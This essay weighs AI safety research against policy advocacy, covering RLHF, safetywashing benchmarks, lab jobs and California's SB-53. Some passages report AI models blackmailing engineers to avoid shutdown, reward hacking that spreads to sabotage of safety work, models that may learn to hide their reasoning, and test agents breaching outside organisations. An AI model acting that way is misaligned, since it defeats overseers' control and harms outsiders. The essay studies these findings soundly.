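These results don't show that the works were worthless, and nobody knows their true values. But the participants were influential enough that Sempere expected them to help direct several million dollars in grants. Their similar rankings could help a funder choose between two projects, but not judge whether the better one was worth twice as much money or a thousand times as much.

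### Research that an AI company used

It is hard to credit research alone for a law such as California's SB-53, because campaigners and companies also try to shape legislation. A company's own procedures can provide clearer evidence that research affected a decision.

In May 2025 Anthropic released two AI models, Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. The company already tested new models for dangerous abilities. With this release, according to its *System Card* (2025), it also published its first detailed assessment of whether the models were *misaligned*, meaning that they pursued aims their developers did not intend. The assessment covered a wide range of risks that Anthropic's research had identified. Research had therefore changed what the company checked and reported when it released a model.

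The findings also affected Anthropic's plans for training. Its researchers had placed models from several companies in fictional dilemmas, and some of the models blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down. Steen, Le and colleagues wrote on Anthropic's alignment blog in 2026 that the assessment of the Claude 4 models revealed the same kind of problem, among others, and made it clear that the company needed to improve its safety training.

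This case resembles that of the letters American cities were already sending. The researchers worked for the company that had to act, and they could add their tests to an existing process. An outside researcher with an equally good finding would have had to get the company's attention first.

A second example is a training technique called *inoculation prompting*. AI models sometimes learn to cheat on their training tasks, and Anthropic found that a model that learns to cheat can also start to sabotage safety work. The company's researchers tried telling the model during training that cheating was allowed, as The Decoder explains in *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie*. In *Shallow Beliefs* (2026), researchers who used the technique again found that models that had learned to cheat scored about as well on misalignment tests as models that never had.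 One reader's summary, *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, reports that Anthropic already uses the technique to train Claude, though this is weaker evidence of adoption than the company's own account of its tests.

Even a company that accepts a finding may fail to apply it. Many AI models write out their reasoning before they answer. Safety researchers warn developers not to reward or punish that reasoning in training, because a model could learn to hide what it is doing. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes several occasions on which Anthropic did this by mistake. One error exposed about 8% of the written reasoning to the training signal and affected three models before anyone noticed.

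### Signs that nobody will use the work

Someone considering a research job can look for several warning signs before accepting it:

- **Nobody can name the user.** *What's wrong with the EA-aligned research pipeline?* lists an unclear audience and an unclear path to impact among the common problems of people who try research on their own.
- **Every plausible result leads to the same advice.** The research may be interesting, but it doesn't bear on the choice.
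- **Acting on the results would take a new team or budget, and nobody has offered one.** Most of the new letters in American cities failed at this point.
- **The project counts papers and talks but never asks what users did.** Even the Behavioural Insights Team's thorough records did not show which changes cities had kept.
- **Each paper mainly prepares for another paper.** In *Interesting vs. Important Work*, a forum contributor remarks that useful work generally doesn't have a title beginning with "Towards".

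A young field may show most of these signs and still prove valuable. Its first users are usually other researchers, so an applicant can ask whether anyone outside the group has built on the group's results. They can also ask what the group would need to discover before a government or company could use its work, and whether it is closer to that than it was two years ago.

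## How safety research can do harm

Research can change companies' behavior for the worse as well as for the better. In its review of technical AI safety careers, 80,000 Hours calls the risk of doing harm the path's most important downside. It adds that researchers disagree about which approaches might work, and that some think others' approaches increase the danger.

A safety method may make AI systems more useful, which brings in money and speeds up development. People worried about AI count faster development as a harm because it leaves researchers and governments less time to prepare for dangerous systems. Someone who thinks AI poses little danger would probably count it as a benefit. Safety work may also make a company look more careful than it is, or cause damage directly, for example when a test goes wrong.

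### Training on human feedback

The most disputed example is *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). A language model first learns to predict the next word in a huge amount of text, which doesn't by itself make it good at answering questions. In RLHF, the model writes several answers to the same question and people say which they prefer. A second model learns to predict those preferences and scores new answers. Developers then adjust the first model so that its answers get higher scores. This lets them train a model to have qualities that are hard to write down as rules, such as being helpful or polite.

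Paul Christiano worked on RLHF at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020. He saw it as a first step towards supervising AI systems on tasks that people can't judge unaided. But RLHF also made the systems better products, and 80,000 Hours' *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023) says it "arguably sped up the field".

Christiano defended RLHF research in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023), two months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. One commenter replied that RLHF was almost the only difference between ChatGPT and the older GPT-3. ChatGPT had started a race between Google and Microsoft, and had reached an estimated 100 million monthly users within two months. The commenter guessed that ChatGPT had the same effect as an extra $10 billion invested in AI, and attributed most of that effect to RLHF.

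Christiano thought that RLHF had mattered much less to ChatGPT's success. He argued that companies could make a chatbot nearly as good by training a model to imitate good answers. He thought ChatGPT took off because it was easy to use and because few people had noticed how much language models had improved. He also thought other researchers would have developed RLHF once it became commercially important. One benefit of RLHF is that several more ambitious safety methods build on it, including one in which AI systems debate each other in front of a human judge. He conceded that most of these methods had not worked well on models as small as GPT-3, so safety researchers could perhaps have waited to develop RLHF.

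The evidence about RLHF's commercial importance is thin. OpenAI released one version of GPT-3.5 that learned from highly rated answers and a later one that used RLHF. Christiano said that comparisons of the two showed a real but modest improvement, though they may also have learned from different text. The commenter pointed to Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which apparently hadn't used RLHF and behaved so badly in early 2023 that they called it "economically unviable". But the claim that Bing hadn't used RLHF was an outsider's guess, and Christiano thought Microsoft had just trained it poorly.

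The critics are right if RLHF itself made chatbots popular, companies would otherwise have taken much longer to find something as good, and safety researchers lost more from the faster pace than they gained from having the method early. Christiano is right if good substitutes existed or were coming soon, and having RLHF early let safety researchers make progress worth the small loss of time.

Another commenter argued that the work was neutral if other people would have developed RLHF anyway, and harmful if they wouldn't have. Christiano answered that the main effect of most science is to make things happen sooner. That is a good answer, but it implies that the work also brought about the commercial effects sooner.

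Christiano guessed that his own work had brought powerful AI forward by a few days, and that releasing ChatGPT had brought it forward by one to four weeks. A commenter estimated 8 to 16 weeks for ChatGPT. As a rough calculation, if a method brings dangerous AI forward by two weeks and 600 people work on technical safety, the field loses 1,200 weeks of work, or about 23 researcher-years. To be worthwhile, the method would have to save safety researchers more time than that. If 3,000 people work in the field by then, the threshold rises to about 115 researcher-years.

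This calculation leaves out what governments could have done with the extra time. It also treats every week as equally useful, whereas Christiano expects most effective safety work to happen when systems are close to being dangerous. Losing a week from that final period would therefore do more harm. He doubts that the lost time would come from that period, because companies that start slowly can later catch up by spending more, which would make the final period shorter and more hectic. But early commercial success can lead companies to build more chips and data centres, in which case slowing down early would also leave more time at the end.

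### When safety scores measure capability

Companies often report safety progress using *benchmarks*, standard sets of test questions or tasks. A new model may get a higher safety score merely because it is better at answering questions. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) tested how common this problem was.

Ren and colleagues collected the results of 26 chat models from 2024 or earlier on 12 tests of general ability, such as mathematics, medical knowledge and common sense. They combined these results into one capability score, weighting each test so that the score captured as much of the difference between models as possible. It accounted for 71% of the variation. They then checked whether the models that ranked highest on capability also ranked highest on each safety benchmark. A correlation of 100% means the two rankings are identical, and −100% means one is the reverse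 of the other. The capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another, and Ren and colleagues called anything below 40% low.

| Safety benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Gives the kind of answers people prefer | 78.7% |
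| CrowS-Pairs | Shows less social stereotyping | 28.5% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resists prompts designed to defeat its safeguards | −31.4% |
| Sycophancy | Doesn't just repeat the user's opinion | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

Around half of the safety benchmarks mostly tracked general capability. On some of the others, more capable models did worse because they were more likely to tell users what they wanted to hear, or had more knowledge that could help someone make a weapon.

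How closely a calibration score tracks accuracy can depend heavily on the scoring rule. A model is well calibrated if, for example, the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right 70% of the time. One common measure, the Brier score, is the average squared gap between the model's stated confidence and the result, which counts as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better. A model that is always 50% confident and right half the time gets 0.25, while one that is always 90% confident and right 90% of the time gets 0.09. Both are perfectly calibrated, so the second scores better only because it is right more often. Ren and colleagues found a 95.5% correlation between Brier scores and accuracy in language models, but only a 20.1% correlation between accuracy and a measure that isolates calibration.

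A property can be important even if the correlation is high, but a high correlation suggests that companies will improve it anyway as they build better models, so an extra safety researcher would probably add more elsewhere. A low correlation doesn't show that a benchmark is any good. Researchers can test whether a particular method improves safety by comparing the same model's results with and without it. Ren and colleagues agree, but say that people often ignore such rules once a benchmark becomes popular.

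"Safetywashing: Do AI Safety Benchmarks Actually Measure Safety Progress?" defines safetywashing as presenting capability gains as safety progress. It attributes the practice partly to companies seeking good publicity and researchers seeking grants, and partly to people assuming that anything a safety team produces is safety research. Its most sweeping conclusion is that theoretical work on aligning AI with human aims is a counterproductive guide to research priorities. The correlations it reports between safety benchmarks and general capabilities don't show that, because the study left out areas without established benchmarks, such as detecting hidden behaviour that an attacker has planted in a model.

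Later studies have used newer models and found further problems. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, including 39 for safety. Benchmarks meant to measure the same safety property often ranked the models differently. The accuracy score from BBQ, a test of social bias, agreed more closely with tests of reasoning than with other tests of bias. This score is often the only bias result companies report for new commercial models. Ren and colleagues had already warned about one part of BBQ.

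Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, examined four benchmarks for AI *agents*, systems that carry out tasks using software tools. In one benchmark, R-Judge, a model labels records of agents' actions as safe or unsafe. A program that always answered "unsafe" would beat five of the 21 models on the main score. That score had a 76% correlation with a test of general knowledge. Another R-Judge measure, the share of safe records that a model recognised as safe, had an 85% correlation with the knowledge test among the first nine models tried, but only 16% once more models were included. Because the correlation changed so much, the 2024 results from Ren and colleagues, who had only 26 models, should also be treated with caution.

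Even a safety score unrelated to capability may be a poor measure of actual danger. In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 benchmarks and found that 81% covered only already known risks. They point out that halving a model's score for toxic language doesn't necessarily halve the harm the model does. More encouragingly, *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of how AI agents fail, found that training aimed specifically at safety reduced agents' vulnerability by more than general improvements would predict. Safety research can therefore add protection that companies wouldn't get just by building more capable models.

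A safety method can mislead its developers as well as the public. RLHF rewards answers that look good to the people judging them, so a model may learn to hide its faults. Christiano's reply to this concern was that researchers can still train models without RLHF to study their faults. One expert quoted in 80,000 Hours' *Anonymous advice* warns that even a real gain in safety can be dangerous if it hides signs of a later problem or encourages a company to release a model it would otherwise have held back.

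### Safety jobs at AI companies

A company that employs respected safety researchers may recruit staff and reassure governments more easily, whether or not it follows the researchers' advice. Effective altruists therefore disagree about taking safety jobs at *frontier companies*, those that build the most advanced AI systems.

The main argument for taking such a job is access. 80,000 Hours notes that staff can use stronger models, more computing power and information that outsiders lack, and can work directly with the people who will apply their findings. A careful company may also influence its competitors. In 2023 Anthropic published a policy that tied its AI development to safety measures, which seems to have led OpenAI and Google DeepMind to write similar ones. But such influence may not last. In February 2026, Semafor reported that Anthropic had eased its safety restrictions to avoid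 slowing development.

*Several promising software engineers have asked me*, a post on the movement's forum, argues against joining an AI company. The post says that no company has described a workable way to align AI that is smarter than people, and that one more researcher wouldn't improve the odds much. A researcher who did find something important might also be unable to share it outside the company. These are good reasons to expect little benefit, but they don't show that the job does harm. If one researcher barely affects a company's safety, they may barely affect its speed or reputation either.

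Colleagues may also gradually persuade a new recruit that the risks are smaller than they seemed, and high pay makes it harder to leave. Until May 2024, OpenAI used financial incentives to get departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise it. Such agreements matter because resigning publicly is one of the few ways safety staff can take back the credibility they lend a company. Some safety-focused employees did resign from OpenAI that spring. 80,000 Hours' *What should you do next?* gives examples of people who used their experience elsewhere, including Jade Leung, OpenAI's former governance lead, who became chief technology officer of the UK government's AI Security Institute. These examples were selected as successes, so they don't show what usually happens to people who take such jobs.

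Jobs that make AI more powerful are harder to defend. 80,000 Hours asked 22 informed people whether someone worried about AI should take such a job, and *Anonymous advice* contains the 11 replies. One respondent thought it unacceptable to publish advances or make AI companies look profitable while nobody had a plan for avoiding disaster. Another thought the market already rewards such work so heavily that a few more people would make little difference, and that useful safety ideas might come from it. A third expected junior staff to do more good through what they learned than harm through what they contributed. The respondents are anonymous, so readers can't weigh their views by their track records.

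Some people defend taking harmful jobs by arguing that someone else would do them anyway. 80,000 Hours replies that the person who gets the offer is probably better at the work than the next candidate, and so would do more harm if the work is harmful. Its rule of thumb is to avoid jobs that mainly speed up progress towards AI that could transform society. It thinks that safety research and protecting models from theft often pass this test, but that most jobs at frontier AI companies don't. In 2024 it said that it had no definite answer about working at these companies, and that even people who agreed about the nature of the risks disagreed about the jobs.

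### Damage from tests

Safety researchers test AI systems to find out what they can do before anyone misuses them, and these tests can harm outsiders. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test, according to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. The same month, Anadolu Agency reported Anthropic's disclosure that its models had breached three outside organisations during tests.

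Companies need such tests to decide whether a model is safe to release, so stopping them altogether could be more dangerous than running them. But the people running a test have much more control over this kind of damage than researchers have over the commercial use of methods they publish. Researchers may also deliberately build a deceptive system to study deception, and one commenter on Christiano's post argued that making such examples realistic would advance AI capabilities.

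### An outside criticism

Most of these critics share the movement's fear of advanced AI, but Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who founded the Distributed AI Research Institute, objects to the movement's whole approach to AI safety. In a 2022 essay for Wired, she argued that the movement had helped to create the race it warns about. Donors who feared dangerous AI gave money to companies that promised to build a safe version, including OpenAI and Anthropic, and these companies then competed to build ever larger models. She also argued that AI was already doing harm, for example by exploiting workers and reinforcing bias.

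Defenders usually reply that the race would have happened anyway. A commenter on Christiano's post notes that language researchers at Google invented the transformer, the design behind modern chatbots, without any safety motive. Defenders also argue that having careful people among the leaders is better than leaving the work to others.

The first reply shows that AI would have advanced without effective altruists, but they may still have sped it up. Christiano himself thought the stronger complaint was about safety-minded people helping to train language models at all, rather than RLHF. 80,000 Hours also accepts that most jobs at frontier companies speed up development. Gebru and many people in the movement agree on that point but disagree about the remedy. The second reply depends on how dangerous advanced AI would be and how much careful companies reduce the danger. Someone who doubts that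 AI could cause a catastrophe has little reason to accept the harms Gebru describes in order to prevent one.

### Questions to ask about a project

One of the experts in *Anonymous advice* thinks that calling a project "capabilities" work says little about whether it is good or bad, and suggests looking at its particular effects. Someone considering a safety project could ask:

- Does it remove an obstacle to more powerful AI, such as the cost of training large models? The expert would avoid such work unless it has a clear safety benefit or careful precautions, but thinks students needn't worry much because few of their projects have large effects.
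- Would companies soon do the work anyway because it makes their products better? If so, the project mainly changes when it happens, and the case for it depends on what safety researchers would do with the extra time.
- Will the problem remain as models become more capable? If it is likely to disappear, a researcher can probably add more elsewhere.
- How will the researchers tell a safety improvement from a general one? They should at least compare the same model with and without the method, and use more than one benchmark.
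- Who will see the results? Secrecy can keep a discovery from speeding up competitors, but it also keeps them from making their own systems safer.
- Can the safety team delay a release or publish bad news? If it can't, the company may gain a better reputation without becoming more careful.
- Who outside the project could an experiment harm, and who is responsible for stopping it?
- What do people who think the approach is dangerous say about it? The expert recommends discussing doubtful projects with others in advance, and expects that most should still go ahead.

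## AI safety research compared with advocacy

Someone who worries that safety research will go unused, or will mostly help companies build better products, could instead try to change what companies and governments do. Until recently, few people in AI safety did this for a living. Several writers in effective altruism now argue that researchers should switch to advocacy, mainly because advocates are scarce.

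### Three researchers for every advocate

Jason Green-Lowe ran the Center for AI Policy, a Washington group that tried to persuade Congress to pass strong AI safety laws. In May 2025 he counted the people working on AI governance in the United States, using the websites of organisations he knew and, for some staff, LinkedIn. He sorted people by job title, counting a "policy analyst" or "fellow" as a researcher and a "communications director" as an advocate, and divided managers and support staff between the two groups. He counted the equivalent of 202.5 full-time researchers and 55.75 advocates, or 3.6 researchers for each advocate. Others usually quote the ratio as three to one.

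The result depends on whom he left out. He didn't count his own ten staff because he expected them to lose their jobs soon. Including them as advocates would lower the ratio to 3.1, while including 64 researchers at three organisations in Britain would raise it to 4.8. He also left out government employees, most professors and everyone doing technical safety research. He made a quick judgement about each person and did not publish the list, so outsiders can't easily check his count.

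Other counts also show more people in research than in advocacy. McAleese's worldwide list has about twice as many people at governance research groups as at advocacy groups. A former employee of the Center for AI Policy thinks a ratio of five to one is more realistic (*And the need for more AIS advocacy work*).

The same former employee guesses that about 2.5% of AI safety funding, or $20 million of $800 million a year, pays for direct advocacy. The estimate ranges from 1% to 15% because many funders do not publish their political grants. Michael Dickens, who reviewed the field for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, also concluded that advocacy is badly neglected. According to the summary of his report, spending on implementing safety ideas is under 10% of spending on research. But Dickens says that he has no background in policy and did not seriously try to estimate how much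 work goes into each.

Green-Lowe also argues for shifting people into advocacy because governance research helps only by making advocates more effective, so its value depends on how many advocates there are to use it. A surveyor is worth having if 1,000 builders will follow the plans, but in a crew of two, both people should be building. He also ranks work by its distance from a law, which changes a company's incentives directly. Asking a legislator to pass the law is one step away, drafting the bill is two, commenting on someone else's proposal is three, and general theory is four. He puts most AI governance papers in the last two groups.

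He also found that many politicians lacked basic information. In December 2024 at least five congressional offices were surprised to hear that existing whistleblower laws did not cover AI developers. Another office later asked him for material explaining what a data centre is. Providing this information requires no new research.

The comparison with surveyors is imperfect because a survey serves one building site, while any number of advocates can use the same paper, as can officials in other countries or people who take up the subject ten years later. Technical safety research may not need advocates, since a company can adopt a method directly, as Anthropic did with its tests for misaligned models. Green-Lowe's ratio is therefore better evidence about governance research than about technical research, which he didn't count.

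### What the ratio implies

Under the logarithmic rule, an extra person adds more to a smaller field. If governance research and advocacy were separate fields of equal importance, one more advocate would add 3.6 times as much as one more researcher. The ratio would differ under other assumptions.

| Assumption | Value of one more advocate, compared with one more researcher |
|---|---|
| Logarithmic rule, Green-Lowe's count | 3.6 times |
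| The same, with the British researchers included | 4.8 times |
| The same as the first row, but research matters three times as much | 1.2 times |
| Value rises with the square root of staff, as it may in a young field | 1.9 times |

All four rows treat the two kinds of work as independent, which can't be right. Researchers achieve little in politics if nobody presents their ideas, and advocates achieve little if they have nothing sensible to propose. Green-Lowe has suggested a formula that takes this into account:

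value = quality of ideas × power of advocacy

If each factor grows in proportion to the number of people working on it, one more researcher raises the total by 0.5% and one more advocate raises it by 1.8%, again 3.6 times as much. The best split of the same 258 people would be 129 of each, which would raise the total by 48%.

The formula therefore supports hiring more advocates, but it doesn't support Green-Lowe's further claim that advocates should outnumber researchers, because when two factors multiply, neither is more central than the other. The present ratio would be ideal if adding 1% more researchers improved the ideas 3.6 times as much as adding 1% more advocates improved their power, but nobody has measured either effect.

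The calculations also assume that new advocates will be as good as existing ones. According to the former employee of the Center for AI Policy, most AI safety advocates have at least ten years' experience. If a governance researcher who becomes an advocate is only a quarter as effective as the existing ones, the advantage of 3.6 falls to 0.9, so the switch does slightly more harm than good. Green-Lowe thinks many researchers could learn the work, but he says the best advocates enjoy meeting strangers and quickly sense how they feel, and he doesn't find these traits common among researchers.

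### What the field's leaders want more of

In February 2026 the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a meeting for people who lead work on catastrophic risks, surveyed those who planned to attend. Of the 59 people who let the organisers publish their answers, 58 answered a question about which fields most needed significantly more resources, choosing up to three from a list of 14. Advocacy, policy and governance, corporate advocacy, and relations between China and the United States received the most votes. Technical safety research came tenth, chosen by 15% of respondents, or about nine people.

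80,000 Hours is apparently referring to this survey when it says that AI safety leaders identified advocacy as the most under-resourced part of the field relative to its importance, but that wording makes the result sound firmer than it is.

One critic said that the organisers had mostly invited people who share the outlook of a few effective altruist hubs, and guessed that this group represents about 30% of thinking on the subject. Before the meeting, the organisers had also drawn attention to particular memos, including some about people using AI to seize power, which might well have made readers want more work on politics. An organiser replied that many attendees had probably answered before reading the memos, and that the attendees' own votes soon decided which memos were most prominent. Another commenter wanted the meeting to include the strongest critics of the consensus, from groups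 such as Pause AI, which campaigns to halt AI development, and from academic machine learning.

Respondents may also have understood the survey differently. A separate question was whether various risks should get more or less attention "on the current margin". The critic suspected that some people imagined dividing a fixed budget, while others asked for more of almost everything. Limiting people to three choices reduces this problem, but it remains unclear what they would cut to make room for those choices. "Policy and governance" also includes research, so people who chose it did not necessarily want fewer researchers.

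This kind of survey measures where people want extra resources to go, so even a perfect one would not show that research matters less than advocacy. Someone who thinks a field should spend 70% of its money on research and 30% on advocacy will vote for more advocacy if the current split is 90% and 10%, even though they want research to get more than twice as much. The vote also goes out of date once the money moves. Technical research received votes from 15% of the 58 respondents. If they had all chosen three fields at random, each field would have received votes from about 21% of them. The result therefore suggests that technical research is a little below average as a place for extra resources, not that respondents thought researchers were wasting their time.

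### How California got its law

The best-documented success for AI safety advocates is California's SB-53. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the law in September 2025, a year after vetoing a stronger bill by the same state senator, Scott Wiener. 80,000 Hours recounts this in its advocacy review, drawing partly on POLITICO's reporting.

Wiener introduced the first bill, SB-1047, in February 2024. Two advocacy groups, Encode AI and the Secure AI Project, helped get it through the legislature despite fierce opposition from industry. After vetoing it, Newsom asked a panel of experts to recommend a different approach. The panel suggested protecting whistleblowers and making companies more open about safety, and Wiener modeled his next bill on its advice.

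| | SB-1047 | SB-53 |
|---|---|---|
| Main requirements | Safety testing before release, and liability for certain harms | Published safety protocols, reports of catastrophic incidents, and protection for whistleblowers |
| What happened | Passed the legislature, then vetoed | Signed into law |

Wiener and the groups sponsoring the new bill filed a placeholder in January 2025, about three months after the veto. Companies argued over definitions until the final hours. To keep the bill alive, Wiener's team limited it to the largest AI companies and dropped a requirement for outside audits. The governor's office was mostly uninvolved until August, when it helped settle the final terms.

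Research contributed most clearly through the panel, which gave Wiener proposals and an expert endorsement. But the panel existed because Newsom had asked for it, after advocates had helped put a bill on his desk. Evidence mattered most once someone in authority had a reason and a procedure for using it, as it did in the American cities that tested their own letters.

The advocates' main contribution was the coalition they had built for SB-1047. It was ready to support SB-53 almost at once, so the veto of the first bill did not waste all their earlier work. Politicians still controlled the outcome. Wiener chose to try again and decided what to give up, and Newsom could have vetoed the second bill too.

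Nobody can observe what California would have done without the advocates. Wiener might have passed a similar law later, or a weaker one at the same time. The advocates' impact would then be the time gained or the difference between the two laws. New York passed a similar law, the RAISE Act, and the Secure AI Project also played a leading role there. That makes it more likely that the group makes a difference, although both states may have been unusually willing to regulate.

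Some of the review's other examples show that victories can be temporary. In 2018 more than 3,000 Google employees signed a letter that stopped the company's AI from being used to choose military targets, but Google has since agreed to let the US government use its models for all lawful purposes. Advocates can also win by blocking a policy, as in 2025, when AI safety groups joined child safety campaigners, artists and state officials to defeat a proposed federal ban on state AI regulation. If the ban had passed, SB-53 might never have become law.

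### What advocates need from researchers

A law that makes companies publish their safety protocols does more good if companies have effective safety methods to put in them. This is the strongest reason to keep funding research while hiring more advocates. *Position* (2024), a paper on the technical side of AI policy, argues that governments urgently need more research to carry out rules they have already proposed. For example, a regulator who approves a model needs a way to track how the company changes it after release.

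Advocates disagree about how much of this work remains. Nick, a contributor to the movement's forum, argued in *Protesting Now for AI Regulation might be more Impactful than AI Governance* (2025) that researchers had probably already done most of the urgent work. He suggested that people who couldn't find research jobs should protest instead, and pointed to the campaign that led to the 1997 treaty against landmines. One reader replied that most of the policies did not seem to be worked out yet, and that finding technical solutions was still a large part of the work.

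Green-Lowe has listed eleven policies that researchers proposed, often years ago, but that nobody had turned into detailed legislation or presented to politicians. This list supports Nick's view. Yet Dickens, who also favours advocacy, wants someone to research what equipment and procedures governments would need to enforce a pause in AI development.

Both sides are probably right about different policies. Lawyers can draft protection for whistleblowers now, because many industries already have it. An international limit on training AI systems is harder, because each country would need a reliable way to tell whether the others were cheating. The landmine ban is an encouraging precedent for policies like whistleblower protection but a poor one for policies like a training limit, because inspectors can recognise a mine when they find one.

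Researchers also get attention that professional advocates might not. In 2023 Yoshua Bengio, a winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, signed a letter calling for a pause in AI development. Geoffrey Hinton, another winner, left Google and warned about the risks. Hundreds of professors and the heads of leading AI companies then signed a one-sentence statement comparing the danger of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war. Campos and Schiff write in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector* that each of these events led to extensive news coverage and helped keep the debate going for months. The July 2026 letter "Pacing the Frontier" also drew on researchers' standing.

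This benefit comes mostly from a few famous people such as Bengio and Hinton, who earned their reputations over decades, so a new researcher can't expect similar influence soon. Some advocates told 80,000 Hours that applicants overestimate how much technical expertise they need. An expert the charity consulted said, "I'd rather you meet 50 people in DC than write 50 pages," and complained that people treat a long research paper as the goal.

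### How advocacy backfires

Bad advocacy harms other people working for the same cause more often than weak research does. A weak paper usually wastes only its author's time, although some safety research does real damage. 80,000 Hours warns that lawmakers and their staff have so little time that one badly run meeting may make them less willing to see other groups. If Green-Lowe is right in estimating that the average congressional staff member can spend only 20 to 30 minutes a year thinking about AI, one bad meeting could use up all of that time.

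The former employee of the Center for AI Policy doubts that groups compete in this way. Representative Bill Foster spoke at an event where the Center's guests demonstrated AI risks, and later attended other events on AI safety. The first event may have increased his interest, but he already cared enough to speak there, and one politician is not much evidence. The former employee is more concerned that advocates could make AI safety a partisan issue or help pass a flawed law that stays in force for decades.

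Dickens thinks people exaggerate these risks. When he reviewed research on protests, he found that peaceful ones tended to increase public support, though violent ones may reduce it. He reasons that less confrontational advocacy should be safer still, but admits he has no direct evidence. The inference is weak for lobbying, where the views of a few officials matter more than public opinion. He also says that some people he respects expect advocacy to backfire by default, and that he doesn't understand why.

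Dickens accepts that much past advocacy about AI risk backfired, because telling people how powerful AI would become encouraged them to build it. The early history of DeepMind fits this. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute to work on advanced AI and later became one of the best-known people warning about it. He introduced DeepMind's founders to Peter Thiel, his institute's main donor. Campos and Schiff recount that Thiel became the company's first investor. Dickens concludes that advocates should stress the dangers of AI rather than its importance. That may help, but an investor who hears that a technology could overpower humanity may still conclude that it will be valuable.

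Success is also hard to recognise. Several groups may work on the same bill and all claim some credit for it, and a good campaign can fail because of industry opposition, a crowded legislative calendar or an unrelated news story. Advocates for AI safety therefore have no better record of measured results than researchers do. SB-53 shows that they can help change the law, but not how often such campaigns succeed or how much safer the new law has made anyone.

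### Two organisations that chose advocacy

The Center for AI Policy spent two years trying to influence Congress. It began with money from Lightspeed Grants and private donors, and was already short of funds when it published its launch announcement, *Introducing the Center for AI Policy and we're hiring*. In spring 2025, Green-Lowe wrote that the usual donors had turned it down and that it would have to close within 30 days unless it found more money. That June, it stopped most of its work and laid off most of its staff. According to its notice, it would need about $150,000 a month to restart.

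According to its former employee, the organisation had by then held more than 400 meetings with congressional offices and briefed over 150 congressional staff at eight events. Offices had accepted its changes to draft bills in three cases, one of which gave a safety office more power. It had also written a model law that would have required licences and independent evaluations for advanced AI. Asked whether this made a difference, the former employee says "we don't really know".

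The account attributes the closure to the Center's internal problems and to funders' standards. The Center hired too quickly, lacked technical expertise and disagreed internally about its direction, and two founding members left early. Funders also seemed to demand more of advocacy groups than of research groups because they thought advocacy was riskier. The author at first blamed mainly the funders, but gave more weight to the Center's mistakes after talking to people who knew how the decisions were made.

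One failed organisation can't show whether funders are biased, since a research group with the same management problems might also have lost its funding. The closure does show that a shortage of advocates doesn't guarantee anyone a secure job in advocacy, because donors create posts only if they agree that more advocates are needed.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute moved from research to advocacy. Eliezer Yudkowsky started it in 2000 to speed up the development of human-level AI, but by 2005 it had begun to work on the dangers. It then spent many years on the mathematics of building safe systems. In January 2024 the institute announced that it would prioritize policy and public communication over research, because it thought technical work was very unlikely to succeed in time. In 2025 Yudkowsky and the institute's president, Nate Soares, published a book for general readers, *If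 Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

This is a striking change for an organisation that helped found the field, but it reflects unusual pessimism about research rather than a finding that the institute's communication was more valuable. Someone who thinks the technical problems are solvable has much less reason to follow its example. The institute's earlier work is also part of the reason it had something to communicate. People in AI safety still use ideas it helped develop, such as "corrigibility", the property of an AI system that lets people correct it or switch it off.

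### What activism might do to research

During a 2023 debate among effective altruists about pausing AI development, Richard Ngo, who then worked at OpenAI, worried that too much activism would damage how well people in AI safety could think. He wanted the field to feel like the early days of computer hacking, full of people excited by technical problems. He feared it would instead become like the parts of environmentalism that oppose nuclear power or carbon capture because these might make people feel better without solving the real problem. He saw one sign of this in an argument that promising safety research was harmful because it made AI companies look responsible.

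Ngo admitted that he was exaggerating both pictures, and he thought public campaigns for strong regulation could be valuable. His deeper reason for favouring research was that people have often underestimated how fast science can advance, so he thought it unreasonable to call technical progress on safety hopeless. He made the same point about malaria, suggesting that effective altruists might come to see their focus on bed nets as a distraction from vaccines and genetic changes to mosquitoes.

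One reader reversed Ngo's two scenarios, so that researchers make steady progress but too slowly, while activists build a broad coalition and win international agreements, much as environmentalists helped direct huge sums into clean energy. Ngo agreed that climate activists had done well at this, but he doubted that AI safety advocates could copy them, because extra money speeds up safety research less than it does clean energy and nobody has a clear way to measure progress in safety research.

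Another reader objected mainly to Ngo's appeal to history. If science often moves faster than people expect, research that makes AI more powerful may do so too, and unexpectedly fast progress helps only if safety gains more from it than capability does. Ngo replied that nobody knows which of the two problems is harder. That is a fair answer to someone who is sure that safety research will fail, but it offers little reassurance to anyone who thinks it would be catastrophic if AI capabilities advanced faster than safety research.

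Most readers who voted seemed to disagree with Ngo. The number of people at technical safety organisations has kept growing since then, so activism has not obviously driven researchers away. But there are so few professional advocates that his prediction has hardly been tested.

### Why the field leans towards research

If the people in AI safety had chosen research after weighing the evidence, outsiders would have some reason to trust their choice. But if they chose it because they were already researchers, the number of people doing research is much weaker evidence that the world needs more of it.

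The field's history supports the second explanation. According to Campos and Schiff, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute shaped the field's early ideas and treated AI risk largely as a technical problem. People who worked on climate change and animal welfare presented their causes early on as social problems and built mass movements. From about 2015, a new group that preferred practical experiments and close ties with AI companies became more influential in AI safety. By 2023, the foundation Open Philanthropy had given the field $330 million in grants.

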